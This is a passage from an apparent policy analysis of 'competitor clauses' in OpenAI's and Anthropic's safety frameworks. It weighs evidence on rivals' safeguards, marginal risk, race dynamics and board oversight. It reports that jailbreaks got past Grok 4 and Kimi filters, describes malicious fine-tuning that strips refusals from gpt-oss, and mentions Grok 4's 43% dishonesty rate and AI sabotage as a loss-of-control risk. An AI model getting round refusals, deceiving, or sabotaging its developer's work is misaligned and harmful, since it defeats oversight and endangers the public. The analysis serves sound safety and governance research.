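OpenAI compares a rival's safeguards with those it has committed to, so anyone checking the comparison has to measure both. But OpenAI's own standard, to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, points out that OpenAI doesn't specify what level of assurance would be enough.

A system card is weaker evidence of a rival's safeguards than of its model's capabilities, because the company is vouching for its own protections. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of thousands of harmful requests, even when testers added jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). But xAI wrote the requests, chose the jailbreaks and used another model to grade the answers. It also said it had deployed filters against biological and chemical weapons, but *AI companies have started saying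 safeguards are load-bearing*, a comparison of four developers, notes that xAI did not say what the filters were or how well they worked. Published figures can also change. xAI corrected the results of four evaluations in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after issuing it on 12 August.

A company can meet its own safety standard while falling far short of other companies' standards. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes xAI's misalignment criterion for releasing a model, which is a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 met this criterion with a rate of 43%.

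Public jailbreaks attract more attention than system cards and are easy to overrate. The security testing company Mindgard got two Kimi models to discuss biological weapons and assassinations, but it did not establish whether the information would work, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. Even a jailbreak that produced accurate instructions would show only that the filters could be bypassed. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee its own protections against "continually adaptive attackers". To show that a rival's safeguards are weaker, a tester would have to try the same attacks with the same effort on both companies' models.

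CAISI comes closer to this. It found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison, but was potentially more robust against jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI's clause has no rule for combining a poor result on refusals with a better one on jailbreaks. The evaluators also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. They tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off, so the scores compare the models' capabilities, not how well each company protects its public version.

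Companies sometimes test each other's models. In *Grok 4*, its page offering the model to cloud customers, Microsoft says its evaluations found Grok 4 less aligned than other models it offered in the same way, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft had a commercial reason not to criticize a product it was offering, which makes the finding more credible, but the finding concerns harmful content in general rather than biological weapons. A developer that tested a rival's model in order to use a competitor clause would have an incentive to report that the model was unsafe.

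Comparative indices are the least useful evidence of what a rival has done. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that all the major companies, including xAI, lacked robust safety strategies (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). An index like this can show that a company is generally careless, but it can't show whether a particular filter stops requests for help with a pathogen. It may also reward companies for publishing more. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found that Google DeepMind used filters to block bad outputs but disclosed almost nothing about them, so a lack of disclosure is weak evidence that safeguards are missing.

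It is much easier to confirm that a rival lacks comparable safeguards when its model is open-weight, because users can run the model on their own computers and remove its safety training. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes the security researcher Justin Cappos, who calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless". Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights after the government evaluation. From then on, OpenAI could easily have shown that downloaded copies lacked protection comparable to the filters on its own servers, but showing that the model had reached High capability would have been harder.

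### Security and internal use

A company can use an ordinary account to test a rival's filters, but it can't lawfully probe the rival's security without permission. Companies mostly publish security principles. OpenAI's include multi-factor authentication and giving staff no more access than they need, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that nobody can judge a company's security from such a list. It calls for transparent external audits, the results of staged attacks, and a record of past incidents. OpenAI has declined to share security incidents in the past, and the public learned only later that its internal messages had been stolen in early 2023. If competitors can't verify OpenAI's security, OpenAI presumably faces the same problem when it tries to assess theirs.

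Internal use is just as hard to see. OpenAI says that it now monitors its models in all internal deployments that use tools, and that it believes frontier training should have no live internet access. A competitor can't check either practice from outside, and it can't test GPT-6.1 Astra while OpenAI is holding the model back. If OpenAI invoked its exception over a model that a rival had developed but not released, it would probably rely on leaks, former employees or the rival's own statements, and the public could check very little of this.

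Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed before. The analysis would help competitors, but they would learn about the model up to a month late, and only if Anthropic had made that determination. The external reviewers of its Risk Reports see more, but they are not allowed to disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

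Yet Anthropic's own competitor commitments depend on this kind of hidden information. The company has to judge whether a rival has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and that can depend on how much AI is speeding up the rival's research. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for the speed-up at Anthropic, and estimating a competitor's without such data would be harder. Outside tests help with released models. CAISI, for example, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. But such tests don't show what either DeepSeek or the American companies were running internally at the time.

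### Grok 4 in July and August 2025

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. At an international summit in Seoul the year before, it had joined other developers in committing to disclose what its models could do and to be transparent about its risk assessments. Public evidence about Grok 4's biological abilities at release consisted of little more than general claims about how clever it was.

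Evidence about Grok 4's safeguards appeared almost at once. An anonymous researcher tested the model on 10 and 11 July and published the results as *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025). On 15 July the researcher added that xAI had introduced basic keyword filters for some chemical, biological and self-harm queries, but that these stopped none of the methods in the post. A day later, after talking to a member of xAI's safety staff, the researcher saw no further protections.

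People also disagreed about whether xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and said that Google and OpenAI did something to assess safety before release and document the findings, while xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it was false to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Futurism concluded that outsiders could not tell who was right. Given their affiliations, neither man was a neutral witness.

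xAI published its model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release. It acknowledged that Grok 4's biological abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines", and reported filters on all its products and the near-zero rate of answers to harmful requests. Overall, it judged the risk of malicious use to be low. The card does not describe how xAI protected the model's weights against theft.

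On public evidence alone, OpenAI probably could not have rigorously confirmed that its trigger had been met at any point in those six weeks. In July there were fairly good signs that Grok 4's safeguards were weak, but hardly any proof that the model had High capability in biology. In August there was much better evidence of capability, but by then xAI had also reported new safeguards, and the evidence on how well they worked came mainly from xAI.

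OpenAI could have done better with its own tests. Within days, it could have run its existing biology evaluations on Grok 4 and tried the same jailbreaks on Grok 4 and its own model. If Grok 4 really did answer freely, its abilities would also have been easier to measure. In the second week of July, a careful team could perhaps have met a reasonable standard of proof for the filters, though not for security. It would then have had to start again when xAI added filters on July 15, and again once the August protections were in place.

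The model that xAI described in August was presumably much the same as the one it released in July, so a model with expert-level knowledge of virology was probably available for most of a week with hardly any filters. The test in OpenAI's clause is whether such a scenario "has occurred", and a literal reader could have said in September that it had. But that would have been a poor reason to lower safeguards then, because xAI had already changed its filters. It has changed them again since, and now describes layers of refusal training, filters and monitoring. It also reports that Grok 4.6 is better at both biological work and refusing dangerous requests.

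### How much a warning sign should count

The Grok 4 dispute produced several alarming reports in a week, but together they may not amount to confirmation. A simple calculation shows why, using invented numbers that do not describe any real company.

Suppose that, before looking at the evidence, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival lacks comparable safeguards. Suppose also that a warning sign, such as a missing system card, appears in 80% of cases where safeguards are lacking and in 20% of cases where they are in place, perhaps because the company is slow to publish.

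Out of 1,000 such rivals, 100 would lack comparable safeguards, and 80 of those would show the sign. Of the 900 that have comparable safeguards, 180 would show it too. So 260 rivals would show the sign, but only 80 of them, about 31%, would lack comparable safeguards. Seeing the sign roughly triples the analyst's estimate from 10%, but the rival is still more likely than not to have comparable safeguards.

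If a second sign is independent of the first, it appears in 64 of those 80 cases and in 36 of the 180. Of the 100 rivals with both signs, 64 have the problem, so the estimate rises to 64%. The analyst started with odds of 1 to 9, and each sign multiplied the odds by four (80% divided by 20%), giving 4 to 9 and then 16 to 9. A third independent sign would raise the estimate to about 88%.

"Independent" means that, once we know whether a rival's safeguards are adequate, seeing the first sign doesn't change how likely we are to see the second. If the second sign is a news story that repeats the first, it will appear whenever the first does, whether or not the safeguards are adequate. All 260 rivals with the first sign will also have the second, and 80 of them have inadequate safeguards, so the estimate stays at 31%. If the second sign is a copy half the time and an independent check the other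 half, the estimate rises only to 40%.

Some of the reports on Grok 4 repeated the same evidence. Futurism cited the anonymous researcher's tests, so its article and the original post count as one piece of evidence about the filters. Futurism and Nolan both covered the missing system card and the exchange between Marks and Hendrycks, so they also count as one set of facts. Press coverage of Kimi K3's safeguards mostly traces back to a single evaluation by CAISI and its British counterpart. An analyst should find out who ran the tests before counting reports.

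Clean results also change the estimate. In the same example, if the second test could have found a problem and did not, the estimate falls from 31% back to 10%. A company that wants to use its exception may be tempted to omit such results. Suppose it checks five independent sources and announces only that at least one raised an alarm. That would happen about 67% of the time even if the rival's safeguards were fine, so the announcement should raise the estimate only from 10% to about 14%. Readers need to know how many tests the company ran to interpret one bad result.

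OpenAI's trigger also requires both parts to be true. If there is a 64% chance that the safeguards are weaker and an independent 80% chance that the model is High, the chance of both is about 51%, which would be hard to call rigorous confirmation.

### Who bears the burden of proof

When nobody can establish what a rival has done, OpenAI's safeguards stay in force, while Anthropic's duties to delay do not begin. If the analyst puts the probability at 64%, for example, section 4.3 does not apply, and OpenAI must keep protecting its model as before. This uncertainty puts OpenAI at a disadvantage, so it has a reason to investigate.

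Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors applies only if all the relevant ones are careful. If Anthropic thinks each of three competitors is 90% likely to be able to make a strong case for safety, and those judgments are independent, the chance that all three can is about 73%. That may well fall short of strong evidence, so Anthropic could think each competitor is probably careful and still not have this duty. Its duty when it is in the lead has a similar problem, because a competitor's plans are about the hardest thing to know.

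The incentives to investigate also differ. Anthropic would gain little commercially from discovering that its competitors are careful, since the discovery could oblige it to delay. It hopes that competitors will "invest in legible demonstrations" of their safety, which would reduce the need to investigate. But a competitor that protects its model well and says little about it would leave Anthropic as free to go ahead as a reckless one would.

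Anthropic's arrangement has some merit, because if the company had to delay until it could prove that a competitor was reckless, a reckless competitor could hold it back simply by being secretive. But OpenAI's arrangement seems better suited to lowering safeguards that already exist. Wrongly removing a filter may help somebody build a weapon, which is much worse than losing some customers and frustrating some biologists by wrongly keeping one. OpenAI's burden of proof protects the public only if the company uses section 4.3, however, because section 4.2 has no such burden.

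Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to apply its scenarios, and says that it may pause anyway. Its leaders could therefore decide that a 73% chance is reason enough to wait, but they could also go ahead without breaking any commitment in the appendix.

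## Judging whether weaker safeguards would raise total risk

Suppose OpenAI has confirmed that a rival sells a model with High capability in biology and hardly any filters. Even then, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards only if it judges that doing so would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. That judgment is about what people would do with OpenAI's model if its filters were weaker, so confirming what the rival did doesn't settle it.

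In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) treat this judgment as the last of three steps, after checking the rival's capabilities and its safeguards. A company has to decide how large an increase in total risk would be meaningful, then work out which safeguards it could lower, and how far, without raising risk by that much. They found that companies' frameworks do not explain how to do any of the three steps.

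### Would the wrongdoer have used the rival's model anyway?

If a firm weakens a filter, some of the people who then misuse its model could have got the same help from the rival's. This harm is called substitution, because it would have happened anyway. Addition is harm that the rival's model would not have caused, for example because the second weak system reaches new users, fails in new ways, or gives thieves another set of weights to steal.

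In a hypothetical case, a rival's system creates a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, and a firm's own system creates a 0.1% chance. The firm then relaxes its safeguards, which raises its own figure to 0.5%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of a year without a catastrophe falls from 98% × 99.9% to 98% × 99.5%, so the total risk rises from about 2.1% to about 2.5%.

Under full substitution, everyone who would misuse the firm's model would otherwise have done the same harm with the rival's. The extra 0.4 percentage points are then already included in the rival's 2%, so the total risk barely changes. If half of the extra risk is substitution, the total rises to about 2.3%.

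People who agree on the numbers can still disagree about whether the increase is meaningful. In the independent case, the firm's own risk rises fivefold, but total risk rises by less than a fifth. OpenAI could call an increase of 0.4 percentage points small, but if a catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, that increase means an average of about 40 more deaths a year, which few people would call small.

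A firm can't track where the attackers it turns away go next, so it has to estimate the share of substitution indirectly. It could give the same dangerous tasks to the rival's public model and to its own model with the proposed weaker filters. Any task that only its own model can do counts as added risk. The firm should also test the two models together because, as Williams and colleagues point out, people could do more harm with two models that have slightly different strengths than with either one alone.

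*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to turn such results into probabilities. Analysts break a threat into steps and use historical frequencies, past cases and expert review to estimate how likely each step is when no language model is involved. They then estimate how much language models add to the risk. A firm could use the same method but include the rival's model in the baseline. But these estimates rely heavily on expert judgment, and they probably can't distinguish a risk of 2.1% from one of 2.5%.

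### Biology, hacking, theft and loss of control

Substitution is fairly plausible for biological misuse, because a determined attacker can try several models and choose the one that refuses least. A second weak model may not help that person much. But OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about novices, who may use the chatbot they already have. A firm with many more users than its rival would therefore add more risk by relaxing its filters than a small firm would. A second weak model could also help a novice who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, because they could compare the two models' answers. OpenAI's safeguards also include monitoring, which might catch an attacker who tries its model before moving on to the rival's.

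Volume matters more in cybersecurity than in biology, where one engineered pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe. Cybercriminals do more damage the more attacks they can run, and a second provider with weak safeguards gives them more computing capacity and somewhere to go when the first bans them. Even if a rival's model crosses the same threshold, it may be a poor substitute because it can be much weaker at particular attacks, as Kimi K3 was in the Chrome tests. But filters that block attackers also block some network defenders, so relaxing them could reduce some risks.

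Weakening security against weight theft adds less risk when a rival's equally capable model is public than when it is only badly guarded. If anyone can download the rival's model, a thief gains little by stealing another, so this is about the strongest case for treating one model as a substitute for the other. Williams and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows lower security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than less secure public ones. The European Union's code of practice also seems to permit comparisons with open models for security, though it is less clear about safety. But nobody outside the rival has its closed model until someone steals it, and a second badly guarded model gives thieves another chance to get one. If a thief has a 10% chance of success at each of two companies, and the attempts are independent, the chance of stealing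 at least one model is 19%.

Substitution hardly applies to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people can't stop it, because no attacker is choosing between two models. If a firm fails to notice that its own model is sabotaging its work, a rival's poor monitoring doesn't make the sabotage less harmful. *marginal risk is bs*, a blog post, compares this to a laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic and learns that another laboratory is equally careless. One such laboratory creates about an 11% chance of a pandemic over a year, and two independent ones create about 21%.

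The post acknowledges in a footnote that AI developers use similar technology, so their failures may not be independent. If two systems would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total risk is only the larger of their individual risks. A second catastrophe also adds nothing if the first has already killed everyone. A commenter on the post imagines developers who each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, with a 90% chance that the first one built kills everyone. With two developers the chance of extinction is 86.4%, and with three it is 89.28%. The third developer adds less than three points only because the first two have already made extinction so likely, so a small marginal risk can be a sign that the baseline is very high.

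OpenAI's exception applies to AI self-improvement on the same terms as to biology. But the argument that attackers would go elsewhere is much weaker for self-improvement, where loss of control is one of the main concerns.

### When several firms relax

So far only one firm has relaxed its safeguards. According to Williams and colleagues, at least six companies' frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models as of October 2025. One careless developer could therefore give several others a reason to lower their safeguards at the same time.

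Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the worst firm creates a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe and four others create 0.1% each. If the risks are independent, the total is about 2.4%. If the four firms then weaken their safeguards one after another, each raising its own risk to 1.9%, just below the worst firm's, the total rises to 4.2%, 5.9%, 7.6% and finally 9.2%.

None of the four firms has broken a promise to stay more protective than the rival. That promise keeps each firm's own risk below 2% but does not limit the combined risk, which could approach 9.6% with five firms and 18% with ten.

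Comparisons with other systems don't have to lower standards. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This holds a new railway to good practice, but a competitor clause only requires a developer to be safer than competitors with bad practices. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

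A jump from 2.4% to 4.2% would surely fail OpenAI's condition on overall risk, but the four firms could move gradually. If each goes from 0.1% to 1.9% in six equal steps, they make 24 separate decisions, each adding less than 0.3 points to the total. Firms that regard anything under half a point as too small to matter could approve all 24. *marginal risk is bs* likewise argues that a company can make its marginal risk look acceptable by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines can produce this "boiling frog" effect, in which absolute risk rises undetected across the industry.

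Weaker safeguards can raise later risk even under full substitution, where every attacker uses the weakest model available. At first, the total stays at 2% however far the other four firms relax, as long as they remain below 2%. If the worst firm then repairs its filters and reduces its own risk to 0.1%, attackers can move to a firm that relaxed to 1.9%, so the total falls only to 1.9%. It would have fallen to 0.1% if the other four had kept their safeguards.

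So even if a firm's filters make no difference today, they may determine whether a rival's later improvement does. Once all five firms have weak filters, each can correctly say that strengthening its own would achieve little, because attackers would go to the others. The firm with the weakest filters could use the same argument to avoid repairing them in the first place. This is a serious problem for a clause with no end date, because a firm that assesses only the immediate effect of relaxing its filters would miss it.

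### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

OpenAI carried out a marginal-risk analysis in August 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so tests of the released version would have shown little about what an attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could, using what they call malicious fine-tuning.

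They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles.

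For biology, they compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged below High. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse than o3 on their other biology tests. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most of the biology tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before retraining.

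In cybersecurity, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, the only model it was compared with, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the retrained model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker searching open-source code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

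The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI was not using its competitor exception here, because it had found the model below the threshold in absolute terms. The comparison with other open models was additional support. A firm that invokes the exception has a model above the threshold, so it would have to rely on the comparison.

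The comparison was also imperfect, in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other companies' models, so they underestimated what attackers could already do and probably overestimated what gpt-oss added. But in biology they used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from closed models. This assumes the public version's safeguards gave no protection, which makes the existing danger look larger and the contribution of gpt-oss smaller. They also measured only test scores, and noted that a model could be more useful to an attacker for other reasons, such as being easier to retrain or inventing fewer false answers.

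The models in the comparison were soon out of date. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Attackers can now download GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated close to a model much newer than o3. They probably gain less from gpt-oss than they did in August 2025, so its marginal risk has most likely fallen.

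The absolute risk from gpt-oss may have risen. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools, and attackers can use the same weights with better tools as they appear. OpenAI cannot take the weights back, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this irreversibility makes checks before release more important. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers retest a model when its training, tools or form of release changes materially. The conclusion that gpt-oss was below High in August 2025 therefore does not establish that it is below High with the tools of late 2026.

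The next developer to release an open model could also count gpt-oss among the models attackers already had. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could push the frontier to High or Critical without any single large jump, so they say developers should consider absolute risk too.

### A race in which knowledge can be dangerous

A firm that relaxes its safeguards may also change what its rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competitors choose their level of safety when each wants to be first.

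In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than safety level does.

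Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a Nash equilibrium, each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices. Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning, but it also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Safety therefore tends to fall as enmity or the number of teams increases.

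When every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team always wins. It takes just enough risk to stop the second team from trying to overtake it, so it cuts safety when it learns that a rival is close. Its safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead, again up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 accepts a 70% chance of disaster, whereas a team with a lead of 1 can be completely safe.

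With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the model gives no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The chance is about 33% if each team knows only its own capability and about 42% if they know each other's too. With enmity (*e*) and μ both at 0.5, the chance is 50% with no knowledge, 78% if each team knows only its own capability, and 67% if teams know all capabilities. In this model, having no knowledge is never riskier than having some, but once teams know their own capabilities, learning about their rivals' can lower the risk when both enmity and μ are low.

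This is awkward for competitor clauses, since a company has to study its rivals to apply one. Anthropic's commitment to delay while it has a clear lead closely resembles the behavior of the leader in the model, which is more careful when it is far ahead.

However, the model makes the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that every increase in safety slows a team down, and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Because of the last assumption, the model cannot show how risks from several developers add up, since a second poorly safeguarded system does no harm. The teams also choose only once, so they cannot respond if one of them breaks an understanding. Finally, the race in the model becomes more dangerous when teams know about their rivals' capabilities, whereas a competitor clause also depends on rivals' safeguards.

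Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can respond to each other over time. In their model, two firms keep adjusting how fast they develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low, hold back when it is high, and may do either when it is in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

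Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem closer to the present industry, in which companies release models every few months and watch each other closely. Their result therefore gives some reason to want companies to know more about each other's internal progress. But the result is theoretical and assumes that the firms' actions don't affect the speed of safety research.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave in such races. Participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. AI executives with boards and lawyers may behave differently from people playing a game. But if companies behave at all similarly, a firm that relaxes its safeguards should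 expect some rivals to follow, and should include the risk from those rivals' weaker safeguards in its estimate.

### The case for marginal-risk reasoning

Defenders of marginal-risk reasoning can point out that a safeguard has drawbacks even when it prevents no harm. A biology filter turns away legitimate researchers as well as attackers, and the staff who maintain it could be doing something more useful. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* says that attention to marginal risk helps keep measures proportionate to the danger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the clearest case, an open model that adds minimal risk because it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Williams and colleagues criticise comparisons with competitors but still call marginal risk in general a sensible approach. They say it is usually easier to measure than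 absolute risk because catastrophes are so rare.

Defenders can also argue that one firm's restraint achieves little. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing through the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts. The period lasts 18 months in the model, but would last 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. If one company slows down alone, the others slow only partly, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. Gan models the speed of research rather than filters, and takes several inputs from an illustrative scenario, so the figures are not forecasts. But the results support the view that a firm shouldn't make large sacrifices alone if rivals will cancel out most of the benefit.

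Gan's model also shows why that firm may be a poor judge of total risk. Each company gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. In Gan's main case, racing leads to a 75% chance of catastrophe and the common rule to about 4%, even though no company in the race could do better for itself by slowing down. If companies choose safeguards in the same way, each could sincerely judge that weakening its own is worthwhile, and all of them could end up worse off.

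I think the strongest reply to the ratchet is that it is an objection to a moving baseline, and defenders can give that up.

The *International AI Safety Report* says that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk, because otherwise small increases could add up to an unacceptable level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts standard tools such as internet searches as a basis for comparison, but rejects using all available models, because some of them are unsafe. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already released, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use.

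OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline for High capability in biology, but it has not fixed a baseline for deciding whether relaxing safeguards would meaningfully increase overall risk. Suppose the baseline in the five-firm example stayed at 2.4% and total risk could rise by no more than half a percentage point. If each firm counted the steps the others had taken, the second of the 24 small steps would exceed the limit.

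## Leaving the decision to executives or the board

Honest people can disagree about what counts as a meaningful rise in total risk, so it matters who decides. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive normally does. Boards and trustees can step in, but often only afterward.

### How a request would move through OpenAI

Suppose a rival has released a biology model with weak safeguards, and a product team at OpenAI wants to loosen the filters on OpenAI's own model. Section 4.3 has no procedure for this, so the request would presumably take the usual route, from staff to the SAG and then to the chief executive or a delegate.

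The SAG has little power to resist OpenAI's leadership, which appoints the group's members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the SAG. OpenAI stated this explicitly so that the group could not "filibuster". The SAG's advice may still influence leadership, because OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and a chief executive who overrules a written objection takes a personal risk. But if leadership acts without the SAG, there may be no written objection.

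In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). This doesn't guarantee that either body will see a particular decision, though it may just be loose wording for a general audience.

OpenAI's leadership also controls the clause itself. The SAG recommends changes to the framework and leadership makes the final decision, as with any other decision. An executive who found the conditions in section 4.3 inconvenient could therefore propose to rewrite them. Anthropic's executives can't change their company's policy alone, because the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

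### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse decisions. The Decoder described a similar arrangement in 2024, in which the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release.

The SSC has had clearer powers since October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and agreed not to object in return for conditions that OpenAI accepted. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the SSC belongs to the nonprofit and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.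 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who vocally criticized the original plan, also concludes that the committee can block a release.

If the chief executive used the competitor exception in section 4.3 to lower the required safeguards, and a model then met the lower requirement, the committee could still stop its release.

The committee has delayed models before. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for information had caused delays many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony and finds it encouraging, but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted.

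It is less clear whether OpenAI has to ask the committee first. The memorandum requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. If this means OpenAI needs the committee's consent before it lowers a safeguard, the committee has the final say under section 4.3, even if the framework implies otherwise. If the committee can only object to decisions it hears about, the executives decide, and the committee has to learn of a decision in time to object. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not disclosed the contract's wording or explained which decisions it counts as safety and security matters.

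### Who decides that marginal risk plays a "major role"?

Anthropic's specialists draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and send it, with the internal feedback, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must give their own approval only when marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead.

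Suppose a report spends ten pages arguing that a model's protections are good and two arguing that its rivals' are worse. One sensible test would be to ask whether the executives would still go ahead without those two pages. If they wouldn't, the comparison played a major role, however short it was. Anthropic hasn't adopted this test or any other, and hasn't said who should apply one. By default the question falls to the RSO, who makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy but is also one of the two people whose decision might need outside approval.

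Anthropic handles a similar problem better elsewhere in the same policy. A Risk Report on a highly capable model needs external review if it is "significantly redacted", and the RSO, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT can each declare that it is. Anthropic could add the same rule for "major role" in one sentence. As things stand, the board and the LTBT could read an approved report and object that Anthropic should have asked them, but the executives would already have decided.

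Williams and Freund described board and trust approval as necessary whenever a decision is "partly" based on marginal risk. That rule would be much better than the one in the current policy. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The firm could notice a missing board vote, but it doesn't review matters of substance, which arguably include how important an argument was to a decision.

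Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each new model, and they cover models that customers are already using. The rule requires the board and the trust to approve the report, but it doesn't specify what would happen to a model already in use if they refused. The directors could presumably order changes under their general powers.

Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the LTBT regularly, get its approval when choosing external reviewers, and arrange an external review of a Risk Report, public or private, if the trust requests one. The trustees can therefore get a second opinion on a marginal-risk argument even if management does not want one. Without it, they would have to rely on what Anthropic's own staff wrote about the company's rivals.

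However, the second opinion may come too late. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days. Anthropic hopes reviewers will eventually finish before the board and trust consider a report, but it doesn't yet require this. For now, trustees who want to use a reviewer's findings would have to withhold approval until the findings arrive.

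### The case for deciding inside the company

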